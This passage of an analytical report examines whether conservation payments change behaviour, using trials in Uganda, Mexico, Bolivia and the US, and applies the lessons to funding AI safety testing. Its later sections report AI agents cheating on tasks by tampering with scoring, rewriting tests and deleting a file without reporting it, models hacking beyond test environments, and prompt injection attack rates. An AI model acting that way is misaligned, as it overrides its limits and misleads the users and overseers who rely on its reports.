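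The researchers identified 121 villages with private forest owners and surveyed 1,099 of them. They then used public lotteries to assign 60 villages to a two-year programme run by a local conservation charity. The programme offered owners 70,000 Ugandan shillings, about $28, per hectare a year for leaving their trees alone, and required those who joined to enrol all their primary forest. Monitors made spot checks, and the charity paid in cash at the end of each year. The average owner had about two hectares, so a typical participant could earn $56 a year, equal to 5 percent of average household income or 16 percent of the median.

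To measure tree cover, the researchers commissioned satellite images sharp enough to show individual trees. They took the final images after the programme had been running for a year and a half on average, while owners still had money at stake. Tree cover fell by 9.1 percent in villages without the programme and by 4.2 percent in villages with it, so the programme prevented about half of the expected loss, or roughly 5.5 hectares per village. Because the images covered whole villages, this figure already accounts for any owner who protected one patch and cleared another nearby.

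Matching cannot account for characteristics that researchers have not measured, such as whether an owner needs money for school fees or has privately decided never to sell the trees. A lottery balances those characteristics too, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of villages grows. The researchers who ran the Uganda trial checked 20 characteristics and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

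Self-selection can't bias the main result either, because the researchers compared all the villages that received the offer with all those that did not, regardless of who signed up. Randomisation also guarantees that there is comparable unpaid land, whereas matching works only if such land already exists.

A lottery needs many participants. Even with 121 villages, the 95 percent interval around the estimated saving of 5.5 hectares runs from almost nothing to more than 10. A lottery among a dozen AI developers would reveal very little about the average effect of paying them. An alignment research fund with hundreds of applicants could learn more by drawing lots among proposals its reviewers rate about equally.

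The large effect in Uganda was possible because so many trees were being cut. Costa Rica's unpaid forest was losing only about 0.7 percent of its area every 18 months in 2000–2005, so even a perfect programme there could not have saved more than that. Uganda's programme saved 4.9 percent in the same length of time. Within the Uganda trial, Jayachandran and colleagues also found that payments had the largest effects on owners who shared the features that predicted heavy clearing in the unpaid villages.

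The programme's effect depended on who enrolled as well as on heavy clearing. Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled, and the charity judged that 88 percent of these participants kept their forest. Most of the others had not heard of the programme or did not know what it was about. As far as the researchers could predict from the owners' circumstances, those who enrolled were no less likely to clear without the payments than those who didn't. The researchers calculated that if the same number had enrolled but all had been the owners least likely to clear, the programme would have had no effect, even though every participant would have complied and been paid.

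The programme reduced tree loss by a larger proportion than the share of owners who joined. Chance could explain the difference. Participants may also have been planning to cut more than in the past, or their neighbours may have become more cautious about cutting. The lottery shows that the offer reduced tree loss across a village, but not which of these explanations is correct.

By the researchers' figures, the programme paid about $116 for each hectare of clearing it prevented or delayed, compared with $8,400 in Costa Rica. The amounts are not strictly comparable, because the trial counted trees across the whole village and its contracts ran for two years instead of five. But the gap is so large that most of it must come from differences in how much clearing there was to prevent.

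### Whether payments deserve more money

The reviewers' advice to funders differs more than their findings do. Snilsveit and colleagues cannot say with any certainty whether the hundreds of millions of dollars already spent were worthwhile. They call large-scale payments "a high-risk strategy" for limiting climate change and advise funders to build a rigorous evaluation into any new programme. Samii and colleagues see little reason for optimism that current programmes can both protect forests and reduce poverty.

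J-PAL's *Cash for conservation* (2026) is much more favourable. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reviewed six randomised trials and five other studies and concluded that well-designed payments protect nature at low cost. The review cites an estimate that each dollar spent on payments usually brings more than $4 in climate and health benefits, compared with $1.45 for electric-car subsidies and $1.16 for appliance rebates in rich countries. One of the review's two academic leads, Seema Jayachandran, led the Ugandan trial, and the two leads wrote or co-wrote many of the studies it cites.

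Part of the disagreement is about what a funder needs to know. Snilsveit and colleagues ask how certain it is that payments work, and weak studies of large programmes leave a lot of doubt. J-PAL looks at how much benefit each dollar brings, and by that measure a small effect can be good value if each payment is low. The Ugandan programme cost $0.46, including administration, for each tonne of carbon dioxide whose release it delayed. The researchers valued the delay at $1.11 per tonne, 2.4 times the cost.

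That ratio depends on an assumption about what owners would do when the payments ended, so even a well-run trial could not rule out either a loss or a large gain. The figure of 2.4 assumes they would clear faster than usual for four years until they had caught up. If they caught up at once, the benefits would be only 0.8 times the cost. If they returned to their normal rate of clearing, which is roughly what later evidence suggests, the benefits would be 14.8 times the cost.

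Some effects may have been small because the schemes lacked money. *Modest forest and welfare gains from initiatives for reduced emissions from deforestation* (Wunder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies of schemes that aim to reduce carbon emissions from forests, including national payment programmes with a carbon component. Many local projects had planned to fund themselves by selling carbon credits but had sold only about 5 percent of the credits they needed to. The people running them were unsure of future income, so they hesitated to promise landowners regular payments. Evaluations of these projects therefore partly measure the effects of schemes that paid very little.

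Wunder and colleagues also found that project organisers had tended to choose forest that was under little threat, a problem that more money would not correct. The case for expanding payments is strongest for programmes like Uganda's, where clearing is heavy and participants would otherwise clear forest themselves, and much weaker for extending a flat national payment to more low-risk land. Innovations for Poverty Action gives more weight to large government programmes than to small trials, because pilots rarely face the constraints of a national agency, but it still lists payments among 14 promising approaches that need further investment.

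### Why effects differ so much

Wunder and colleagues put the average effect of the forest-carbon schemes at 0.08 on the standardised scale (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.11), which is small but clearly above zero. Payments also compare reasonably well with other conservation measures. Wunder and colleagues found no significant difference between those measures and the forest-carbon schemes. An earlier review by Wunder and other colleagues found slightly larger effects for payments than for protected areas such as national parks (cited in Carrilho and Chervier, 2023, *What influences the effectiveness of forest conservation interventions in tropical regions?*).

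Such an average is of little use in deciding whether to fund a particular programme, because programmes that prevent a similar share of expected deforestation can save very different amounts of forest.

| Programme | Expected yearly loss without payment | Share of that loss prevented | Forest saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, contracts of 2000–2005 | About 0.5% | Nearly all | 0.4 to 0.6% |
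| Mexico, 2012 estimate | 0.8% | About half | About 0.4% |
| Uganda, 2011–2013 | About 6% | About half | About 3.3% |

*The figures for Costa Rica and Mexico are for enrolled land. Those for Uganda are for all tree cover in the villages, including land whose owners did not enrol.*

Payments in Mexico and Uganda each cut forest loss by about half, but Uganda's saved roughly eight times as large a share of the forest each year.

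The newest review supports this explanation. Carrilho, Chervier and Sills (2026), in *What influences the effectiveness of forest conservation interventions in tropical regions?*, examined 58 studies of how the effects of conservation measures vary. Researchers had most often tested the pressure to clear forest, and measures tended to work better where that pressure was higher. However, 63 percent of the studies covered protected areas and only 15 percent, about nine studies, covered payments. The evidence for payments alone is thinner. Wunder and colleagues found larger effects where local pressure was high, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). They found a much stronger link between effects and whether a scheme directed its money to threatened or carbon-rich forest, but all the schemes that did so were in Latin America, so something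 else about the region might explain the link.

Some of the variation comes from how the programmes were evaluated. Wunder and colleagues note that the same researchers reached considerably different estimates for the same programme in different papers, both for Costa Rica and for Ecuador's national scheme, Socio Bosque. They attribute this to differences in what the researchers measured and how they matched land for comparison. When a funder compares two programmes using separate studies, any difference in the results may therefore come as much from the studies' methods as from the programmes.

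Targeting the most threatened land may not work, because a modest payment there may be too small to change the owner's mind. In a trial in Malawi that Innovations for Poverty Action cites, farmers who gave up more income by taking part were more likely to abandon their contracts. The organisation recommends targeting land under moderate pressure, where an affordable payment might change the owner's decision. It makes an exception for forest of very high conservation value, which may justify a higher price. Carrilho and Chervier add that targeting the forests under most pressure is politically difficult, because they are often in places that also attract investment in development.

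## Who signs up, and how contract design changes it

Landowners choose whether to apply for a payment, and the offer is most attractive to those who would have kept their forest anyway. This self-selection helps explain why a programme can have thousands of compliant participants yet save little forest. Funders can counter it through their choice of recipients, prices and contract terms, but each of these remedies has drawbacks.

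### Why a flat payment attracts those who need it least

Suppose an agency offers three neighbours $100 a year each to keep their hectare of forest standing. Ana never meant to clear hers, Bruno could earn $60 a year by clearing, and Carla could earn $150. Ana and Bruno sign, and Ana gains more because she gives up nothing. The agency spends $200 a year and saves only Bruno's hectare.

The agency would rather pay only Bruno, but it doesn't know what the owners plan to do. Asking them doesn't help, because Ana has an incentive to say she was about to clear. *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services* explains that buyers of conservation know less than landowners about what compliance will cost, which makes payments less effective and more expensive.

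An agency that is short of money may lower the payment, which makes the problem worse. At $50, Bruno drops out and Ana stays, so the agency spends $50 and saves no land. To persuade Carla, it would have to offer more than $150 and pay that rate to all three. At $160 each, it would spend $480 to save two hectares, or $240 per hectare saved, compared with $200 when it offered $100.

For *Payment for Environmental “Self-Service”*, Bottazzi, Wiik and colleagues (2018) interviewed 507 households in the Bolivian Andes that had signed contracts with Watershared, a programme run by the charity Fundación Natura Bolivia. Watershared gives farmers goods such as barbed wire, beehives and fruit trees if they agree not to clear forest for crops. Its strictest contracts, for forest along rivers, also require them to keep cattle out. For each piece of land, the researchers asked whether it was suitable for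 crops or cattle, whether the farmer had kept to the contract, and what the farmer would have done without it.

| Farmers' own account | Contracts to keep cattle off riverbanks | Contracts against clearing for crops |
|---|---|---|
| The land was unsuitable for cattle or crops anyway | 28% | 32% |
| The land was suitable, but the farmer broke the contract | 8% | 16% |
| The farmer complied, but would not have used the land anyway | 25% | 39% |
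| The farmer complied, and would otherwise have used the land | 39% | 14% |

*The last column adds up to 101 percent because of rounding.*

With both restrictions counted together, 22 percent of the contracts were additional, covering 13 percent of the area. Bottazzi and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits, because farmers may have moved their cattle or crops to land outside the contracts. Some farmers may also have been reluctant to admit that they had enrolled useless land, although farmers reported about as many violations as the charity's inspectors found.

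The low price probably explains why so few of the contracts against clearing were additional. They paid between $1 and $10 per hectare a year, plus $100 on signing for the strictest contracts, while a hectare of annual crops could bring in as much as $1,000 before costs. Few farmers with a realistic plan to grow crops would give it up for those payments.

Keeping cattle away from a stream usually costs a farmer less and gives the household cleaner water. Most households chose barbed wire as their payment, and about half used it to fence cattle away from water, although the wire covered less than a quarter of the cost of a fence. Contracts to keep cattle out were more likely to change what farmers did if the farmers had joined both for the goods and for benefits such as clean water, rather than out of moral concern for nature. People may not make a change unpaid even when they would gain from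 it, but a small payment may be enough to get them started.

### When obstacles to signing up help

Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, point out that signing up has its own obstacles. Owners have to hear about the programme, attend meetings, understand a contract and trust the organisation offering it. If the cost of conserving were the only barrier, every owner who already planned to keep their forest would enrol. The effect on additionality depends on whom the other obstacles discourage.

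In Jack and Jayachandran's worked example, ten landowners would accept a payment of 5 if signing up took no effort, but five of them would have conserved anyway. Each of the other five produces a benefit of 10, so the programme spends 50 to obtain benefits worth 50. Jack and Jayachandran then add sign-up costs that average 4.5 per owner and vary which owners face the highest costs.

| Who finds signing up hardest | Owners who enrol | Share additional | Benefit per unit spent |
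|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; signing up is effortless | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |
| No particular group | 6 | 17% | 0.3 |
| Owners who would have to change | 5 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Owners who would conserve anyway | 9 | 56% | 1.1 |

Even obstacles that affect everyone equally reduce additionality. An owner who gives up 4 to receive 5 gains only 1, so a small inconvenience is enough to make them drop out, while an owner who gives up nothing gains the full 5 and will put up with a large one. Obstacles help only if they mainly discourage owners who would conserve anyway. In the example, they raise the benefit per unit spent only slightly, from 1.0 to 1.1, and the total gain to society, including the owners, falls from 40 to 15 because the owners bear the trouble of signing up.

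The Ugandan trial happened to have this helpful pattern. About three-quarters of eligible owners had signed a written contract before. These owners were 10 percentage points more likely to join than the others, and they tended to clear more trees when unpaid, perhaps because their earlier contracts had been with timber dealers. Unfamiliar paperwork therefore kept out some owners who would have conserved anyway. However, contract experience and clearing were only weakly correlated (0.14).

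Jack and Jayachandran suggest that agencies could create such obstacles deliberately, as some social programmes do. In a Kenyan study, about 40 percent of households given vouchers for free chlorine to treat their drinking water collected it from a shop, while all the households offered it at home accepted it. Water purification improved by about the same amount in both groups, so the trip to the shop mostly discouraged people who wouldn't have used the chlorine.

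But paperwork can keep out the people a programme would help most. When researchers in the United States helped low-income parents complete the federal application for student aid, the share of their children who finished two years of college rose by eight percentage points. A long application for AI safety funding might similarly deter small developers and favour large ones that have the staff to complete it and had already budgeted for the safety work.

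### Targeting threatened land and varying the price

A more direct remedy is to pay only where harm is likely. Ezzine-de-Blas, Wunder and colleagues (2016), in *Global Patterns in the Implementation of Payments for Environmental Services*, compared 55 schemes. Some chose land either by the threat to it or by how much water, carbon or wildlife each hectare provides, some used both criteria, and some did not target at all.

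In the earlier example, a programme pays 100 owners $100 each when only 20 would have cleared their woods, so each wood saved costs $500. Suppose a forecast identifies 40 owners as likely to clear, including 15 of those 20. Paying only those 40 costs $4,000 and saves 15 woods, at $267 each. If the forecast itself costs $20 for each of the 100 owners, the cost rises to $400 per wood, still below the original $500. But the five owners the forecast missed now clear woods that the flat payment would have saved.

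Forecasts are often wrong in this way because much of what determines an owner's plans is hidden from outsiders. In Uganda, the researchers had surveyed the owners and measured their trees, but their model explained only 28 percent of the variation in how much tree cover changed on unpaid land. A national agency would usually know less about each owner.

A funder can offer low-risk owners less instead of refusing them. If the agency could offer Ana nothing, Bruno $65 and Carla $155, it would save two hectares for $220, less than half the $480 that a flat payment would cost. But it would have to know what each owner could earn by clearing, and all three have a reason to exaggerate. Agencies therefore have to set prices by features that owners can't easily fake, such as slope or soil quality, which only partly predict those earnings. They may also have to explain to neighbours why one receives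 twice as much as another.

About two-thirds of the 55 schemes varied their payments in some way. Ezzine-de-Blas and colleagues found that additionality was more likely where schemes targeted their payments, varied them and enforced their conditions strictly. This evidence is weak because they sorted schemes into only two groups, those with considerable additionality and those with little or none, and relied partly on qualitative accounts. They put about three-quarters of the schemes they could classify in the first group, which is hard to reconcile with the small effects found in most statistical evaluations.

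### Auctions and the cheapest bidder

In an auction, owners name the payment they would accept, and competition discourages them from exaggerating. Auctions can select people who are good at the work. In a tree-planting programme in Malawi, researchers randomly assigned 472 households to an auction or a lottery for the same contracts. Jack and Jayachandran report that auction winners kept more of their trees alive than lottery winners. If few people would have planted trees without payment, a funder should want those who can do it most cheaply. But about half the households had already planted some trees, and the comparison doesn't show how many the winners would have planted unpaid.

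Where many people would comply anyway, a low bid can be a warning. Suppose that taking a field out of farming is worth $100 a year to the public, and that two farmers bid exactly what it would cost them. One has poor soil, bids $20, and has only a 10 percent chance of farming the field if the bid fails. The other has good soil, bids $60, and has a 90 percent chance of farming it. The expected net benefit of each contract is:

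*value of the change × chance that the change is additional − cost to the owner*

For the field with poor soil, this is $100 × 0.1 − $20, a loss of $10, and for the field with good soil it is $100 × 0.9 − $60, a gain of $30. In an auction that accepts the lowest bid, the field with poor soil wins.

Aspelund and Russo (2024), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, found the same tendency in the Conservation Reserve Program. The US Department of Agriculture spends $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year through this programme on ten-year contracts with landowners who take cropland out of production. The department scores each landowner's bid on its price, the environmental sensitivity of the land and what the owner promises to do there, such as planting grasses or trees. It accepts every bid above a cut-off score.

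Bidders don't know the cut-off in advance, so those who just reached it should closely resemble those who just missed it. Aspelund and Russo compared the two groups using satellite data and found that the winners farmed about eight percentage points less of their land. The difference would have been about four times as large if every contract had been additional, so only about a quarter of the contracts near the cut-off were, with estimates ranging from 21 to 31 percent. Aerial photographs of more than 1,000 contracted fields showed no sign of non-compliance, so that doesn't explain the low figure.

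Paying owners who asked for less money was less likely to change how their land was used. The 2016 auction rejected 82 percent of bidders. Among those rejected, owners who had asked for lower payments went on to farm less of the land they had offered. They were probably willing to accept less because they did not expect to farm it.

The department scores bids as though every bidder would otherwise farm the land. Aspelund and Russo used a statistical model to estimate what would happen if the scores reflected how likely each owner was to farm without a contract. Soil quality helped predict this, since owners are more likely to farm productive land. The choice of contract also helped, because owners who offered to plant or maintain trees were especially unlikely to have farmed the land. Better scoring and fewer contracts would raise the net benefit of each auction from $126 million to about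 $410 million. About $110 million of the increase would come from buying fewer contracts.

These gains are simulated, and the model assumes that new rules would not change who bids. Even the improved auction would achieve only about half of what the department could achieve by choosing the best contracts using everything in the model, including each owner's true costs. The model also suggests that no single price would work well for tree contracts, because a price high enough to attract the worthwhile bidders would also attract many who would not have farmed the land. This result is less certain because it extrapolates well beyond the data.

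A government that invited AI developers to bid for funding to run safety tests would face the same difficulty. The lowest bid could come from a developer that had already built the tests for its own use.

### Contracts that cover everything an owner controls

Owners can also choose which parts of their land to enrol. Suppose a landowner has 20 hectares of forest and wants to clear four. She can enrol the other 16, collect the payment and still clear the four without breaking her contract. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) tested a contract that prevents this by requiring owners to enrol all their forest.

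Researchers recruited 64 landowners in the Lacandon rainforest in southern Mexico whose applications CONAFOR had rejected for lack of funds. They randomly offered 33 of them a standard contract, which covered only the forest listed in the application, and the other 31 a contract that covered all their forest. Both contracts paid about $50 per hectare for one year, and owners who cleared any enrolled forest received nothing.

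On average, the owners had left 49 percent of their forest out of their applications. Those with standard contracts later cleared 1.9 percent of the forest they had listed and 28.8 percent of the rest, so they had mostly enrolled the land they meant to keep. The whole-forest contract reduced the loss across all of the owners' forest by 5.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, even though only 71 percent of owners complied with it, compared with 91 percent for the standard contract. Nearly all of the improvement was on land that owners would have left out.

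The whole-forest contract is powerful because the owner risks the entire payment by clearing any of the land. At $50 a hectare, a standard contract can't save land that would earn its owner $200 a hectare if cleared. Under the whole-forest contract, an owner who planned to clear four of her 20 hectares would lose $1,000 by doing so, including the payments for the 16 she meant to keep. She is therefore better off keeping all 20 unless clearing the four would earn her more than $250 a hectare.

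The contract fails when an owner wants to clear too much. If the same owner wanted to clear ten hectares and could earn $200 from each, she would refuse, because she would have to give up $2,000 to receive $1,000. A standard contract might still have saved any hectares worth less than $50 to clear.

Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues estimate that saving a hectare cost about $450 under the whole-forest contract and $2,140 under the standard one, 4.8 times as much. The trial had no unpaid group, so they took the effect of the standard contract from an earlier study of the area. If the standard contract had saved twice as much forest as they assumed, the whole-forest contract would still have been about 2.8 times as cost-effective.

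The trial was also small. When the researchers weighted each owner equally, rather than each patch of forest, the overall difference in clearing was no longer statistically significant, because the benefit came from owners with a lot of forest. Owners might be less willing to commit all their land for five years than for one. A national agency would also have to map all of each applicant's land, which is expensive, and withhold the whole payment from people who clear a small part, which is unpopular.

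A payment for testing AI models would have a similar loophole if developers could choose which models to submit. A contract could cover every model a developer trains, including those it uses only internally, but the funder would first need a reliable list of them.

### Fairness to those who already behave well

People who would have conserved without payment can reasonably object to all these remedies, because they move money away from them. A family that has protected its forest for generations may receive nothing while a neighbour who was about to clear is paid. Costa Rica avoided this by offering to pay anyone who provided the services, but this led to low additionality.

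Removing these recipients can also make a programme less useful against poverty. An owner who gives up $90 of income to receive $100 gains only $10, while one who gives up nothing gains the full $100. Jayachandran (2022), in *The Inherent Trade-Off Between the Environmental and Anti-Poverty Goals of Payments*, found that in the Ugandan trial, owners with low compliance costs gained more from taking part. Poorer households also gained more than richer ones. Excluding everyone who would have conserved anyway would therefore withdraw the payments that raise incomes most, though the agency could use the savings to help poor households directly.

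Targeting may also tempt people to behave badly to qualify. If an agency pays only owners who have recently cleared forest, others have a reason to start clearing. The Conservation Reserve Program guards against this by ignoring what owners did in the five years before an auction. New land qualifies if its owner farmed it for at least four years between five and ten years before the auction. Few owners would farm unprofitable land for years just to qualify for a distant auction, but records that old are a poor guide to what owners plan to do now. Land already in the programme can requalify without meeting this test, and about 70 percent of bidders are seeking to renew an earlier contract.

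If a government paid only AI developers with weak safety testing, developers that had already paid for thorough tests would be subsidising their rivals through their taxes, and others might postpone tests until they could get paid for them. Engel and colleagues recommend using a baseline from before anyone proposed the payment, which would deal with the postponements. But it would not compensate developers that had already paid for tests, and it would soon be out of date in a fast-moving industry.

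## What AI developers would do without being paid

By December 2026, the largest AI developers had legal duties to test their models, had publicly promised to hire outside auditors, and had commercial reasons to do some of this work. A fund that pays for testing or audits has to subtract what developers would have done without its money before it can claim an effect. That amount depends on the task and the developer.

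### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the strongest duties. It sets extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers that sell such models in the EU have had to test them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They also have to reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

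The EU's AI Act lets developers do the testing themselves. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on independent evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

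California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require any particular audit. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise of an outside audit becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

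Developers would therefore do a lot of in-house testing without being paid, at least for large models on sale in Europe. A grant for such tests would mostly pay companies to obey the law, as Costa Rica's contracts did once the country had banned clearing forest. It could still lead to more testing where a developer would otherwise do the minimum, because the AI Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough. It could also fund tests of models that a company uses only internally, which rules written for models on the market may not cover.

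### What companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

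The Accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

In December all six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could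 keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 and not receive a report for a year.

| Source | In-house testing | Outside evaluation | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | Not required | Yes, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Companies choose whether to sign |
| California's law | The company must publish a framework and follow it | The company must explain how it uses outsiders | Yes, with fines |
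| White House Accord | Internal controls and a team to check them | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | No |

Companies have made such promises before. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policies, records the commitments that leading developers made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all said that outsiders as well as staff would test their systems before release. The same four promised outside evaluation again three years later, which suggests that much remained to be done after the first promise, or at least that it had been too vague to settle the matter.

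Anthropic had begun this work before the Accord. Ten days before the signing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was starting to receive the kind of access employees have. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. So even the Accord probably had low additionality for Anthropic on this point, and a grant to hire an evaluator would have less still.

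Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Outside money could make an evaluation more independent without making it more likely to happen. A funder seeking independence should check whether the evaluator's findings changed, since counting evaluations would show no effect.

### How much safety pays for itself

Developers also have a commercial interest in safety. A developer may lose a customer if its coding agent deletes the customer's files, and can face lawsuits and new laws if its model breaks into another company's computers. Some people in AI safety conclude that a developer keeps spending on safety until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If so, outside money for similar work adds little, because the developer would have funded that work anyway.

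Suppose that when a developer has *S* million dollars' worth of testing, the next dollar of testing earns it 100/*S* dollars by avoiding lost sales and lawsuits. The developer stops adding tests at *S* = 100, where the next dollar earns back one dollar. A charity then provides $10 million of the same tests free. The developer still wants $100 million in total, so it cuts its own spending to $90 million. The charity has paid for $10 million of real tests, but the total amount of testing has not changed.

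A subsidy that lowers the price of every test can generally change a testing budget that a fixed gift would leave unchanged. If a government repaid 20 percent of the developer's testing costs, each dollar of testing would cost the developer 80 cents. The developer would keep adding tests until the next dollar of testing earned back only 80 cents, which happens at *S* = 125. The government would pay $25 million, and testing would rise by $25 million. The two amounts are equal because of the invented formula. The tax credits proposed for safety research rely on the same effect, although they also give companies a reason to call more of their spending "testing".

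The same people also argue that companies and governments do more about safety after something visibly goes wrong, so safety work that prevents small failures may reduce the pressure for stronger measures. The Accord fits this pattern. Mascellino links its wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and Basu calls the Accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. If a grant had prevented those incidents, the six companies might have promised less. But this argument is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place, because it depends on small failures happening before a disastrous one and on governments responding well to them.

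Budgets may not adjust as neatly as the model assumes. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, addresses a different question but gives a reason for doubt. Some developers share safety researchers' concerns but are held back by competition, and they choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. Others act because employees, regulators or outside assessors press them to, and they do whatever satisfies those people. Such a developer has no single safety budget. It may skip a cheap, useful test that nobody asks about while paying for an expensive one that regulators like.

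Money for the neglected test would then be additional, since the developer would not have bought it otherwise. But a company that nobody is pressing to run a test may also feel no pressure to act on the result. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had warnings, and paying for another test might have produced another warning that executives ignored.

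Timing is another reason for doubt. A grant might let a developer run a test in March that it had planned for September. If the test finds a fault that engineers can fix in a week, the grant has added about six months of protection, which may be much of the time the model is in use. Comparing the number of tests at the end of the year would not show this benefit.

Some safety work also has little commercial value to any developer, such as methods for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty, or speculative research on controlling systems far more capable than today's. Customers don't ask for either, so a developer following its commercial interest would fund almost none of this work. The argument that outside money replaces company money applies best to work on faults that customers notice.

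### Where developers differ

One such fault is cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. A customer who asks an agent to fix a program does not want it to rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. If all developers faced the same commercial pressure and responded equally well, their agents would cheat at similar rates.

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared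 storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, adds that models from Nvidia and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Those models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

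Suppose a fund offered $1 million for every model that cheats in fewer than 5 percent of runs. OpenAI and Anthropic could claim the money for models they had already released, so they would probably sign up first, as landowners do when their forest is in little danger of being cleared. The money could change more for a developer whose model cheats in half its runs, because that developer has more room to improve. But the high rate doesn't show that $1 million would persuade the developer to improve, just as heavy clearing doesn't show that a farmer would accept $40 a hectare to stop.

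The cheating rate is also only a rough guide to how much a developer does without being paid. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the rate doesn't depend only on the company. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and Google's cheaper line, and either fact might explain part of the gap. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can finish the task honestly. And a developer can spend a lot on a fault without fixing it.

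How developers rank depends on which fault is measured. Gray Swan also tests models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. InternetUA reports that the chance of at least one of 15 attacks succeeding was 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results. The chance was 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A fund that chose recipients by cheating rate might conclude that Google neglects safety, even though its models did best against prompt injection.

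Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason for someone else to repeat a test that OpenAI's models win. But Nvidia's models did badly on 12 new tests that Gray Swan developed with Nvidia.

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". If developers begin to compete on the published scores, cheating rates will fall without any payments. A fund that started paying for lower rates at the same time might wrongly attribute the fall to its payments.

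The five-group grid for landowners also applies to AI developers, but the answers depend as much on the task as on the company. The judgements below are guesses based on public evidence.

| Developer and task | Would it do this unpaid? | Would it apply? | Probable result of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: letting outsiders evaluate its models | Yes, it already does | Probably, since it would prefer others to pay | No new evaluation, though perhaps a more independent one |
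| Anthropic: publishing all the evidence its evaluators see | No, it has withheld some as confidential | Unlikely, because the secrets are worth more than a grant | None |
| SpaceX: cutting Grok's cheating rate to 5% | Not so far | Unclear | An additional result if it succeeds, and wasted money if the fund pays in advance and it fails |
| Moonshot: outside attack tests before it publishes a model's weights | Unclear; it has not signed the Accord | Possibly, if the tests are free and cause no delay | Possibly an additional result |

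The last row may offer the most for the money, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also has the least evidence about what developers would do unpaid.

### A fund that pays for promised audits

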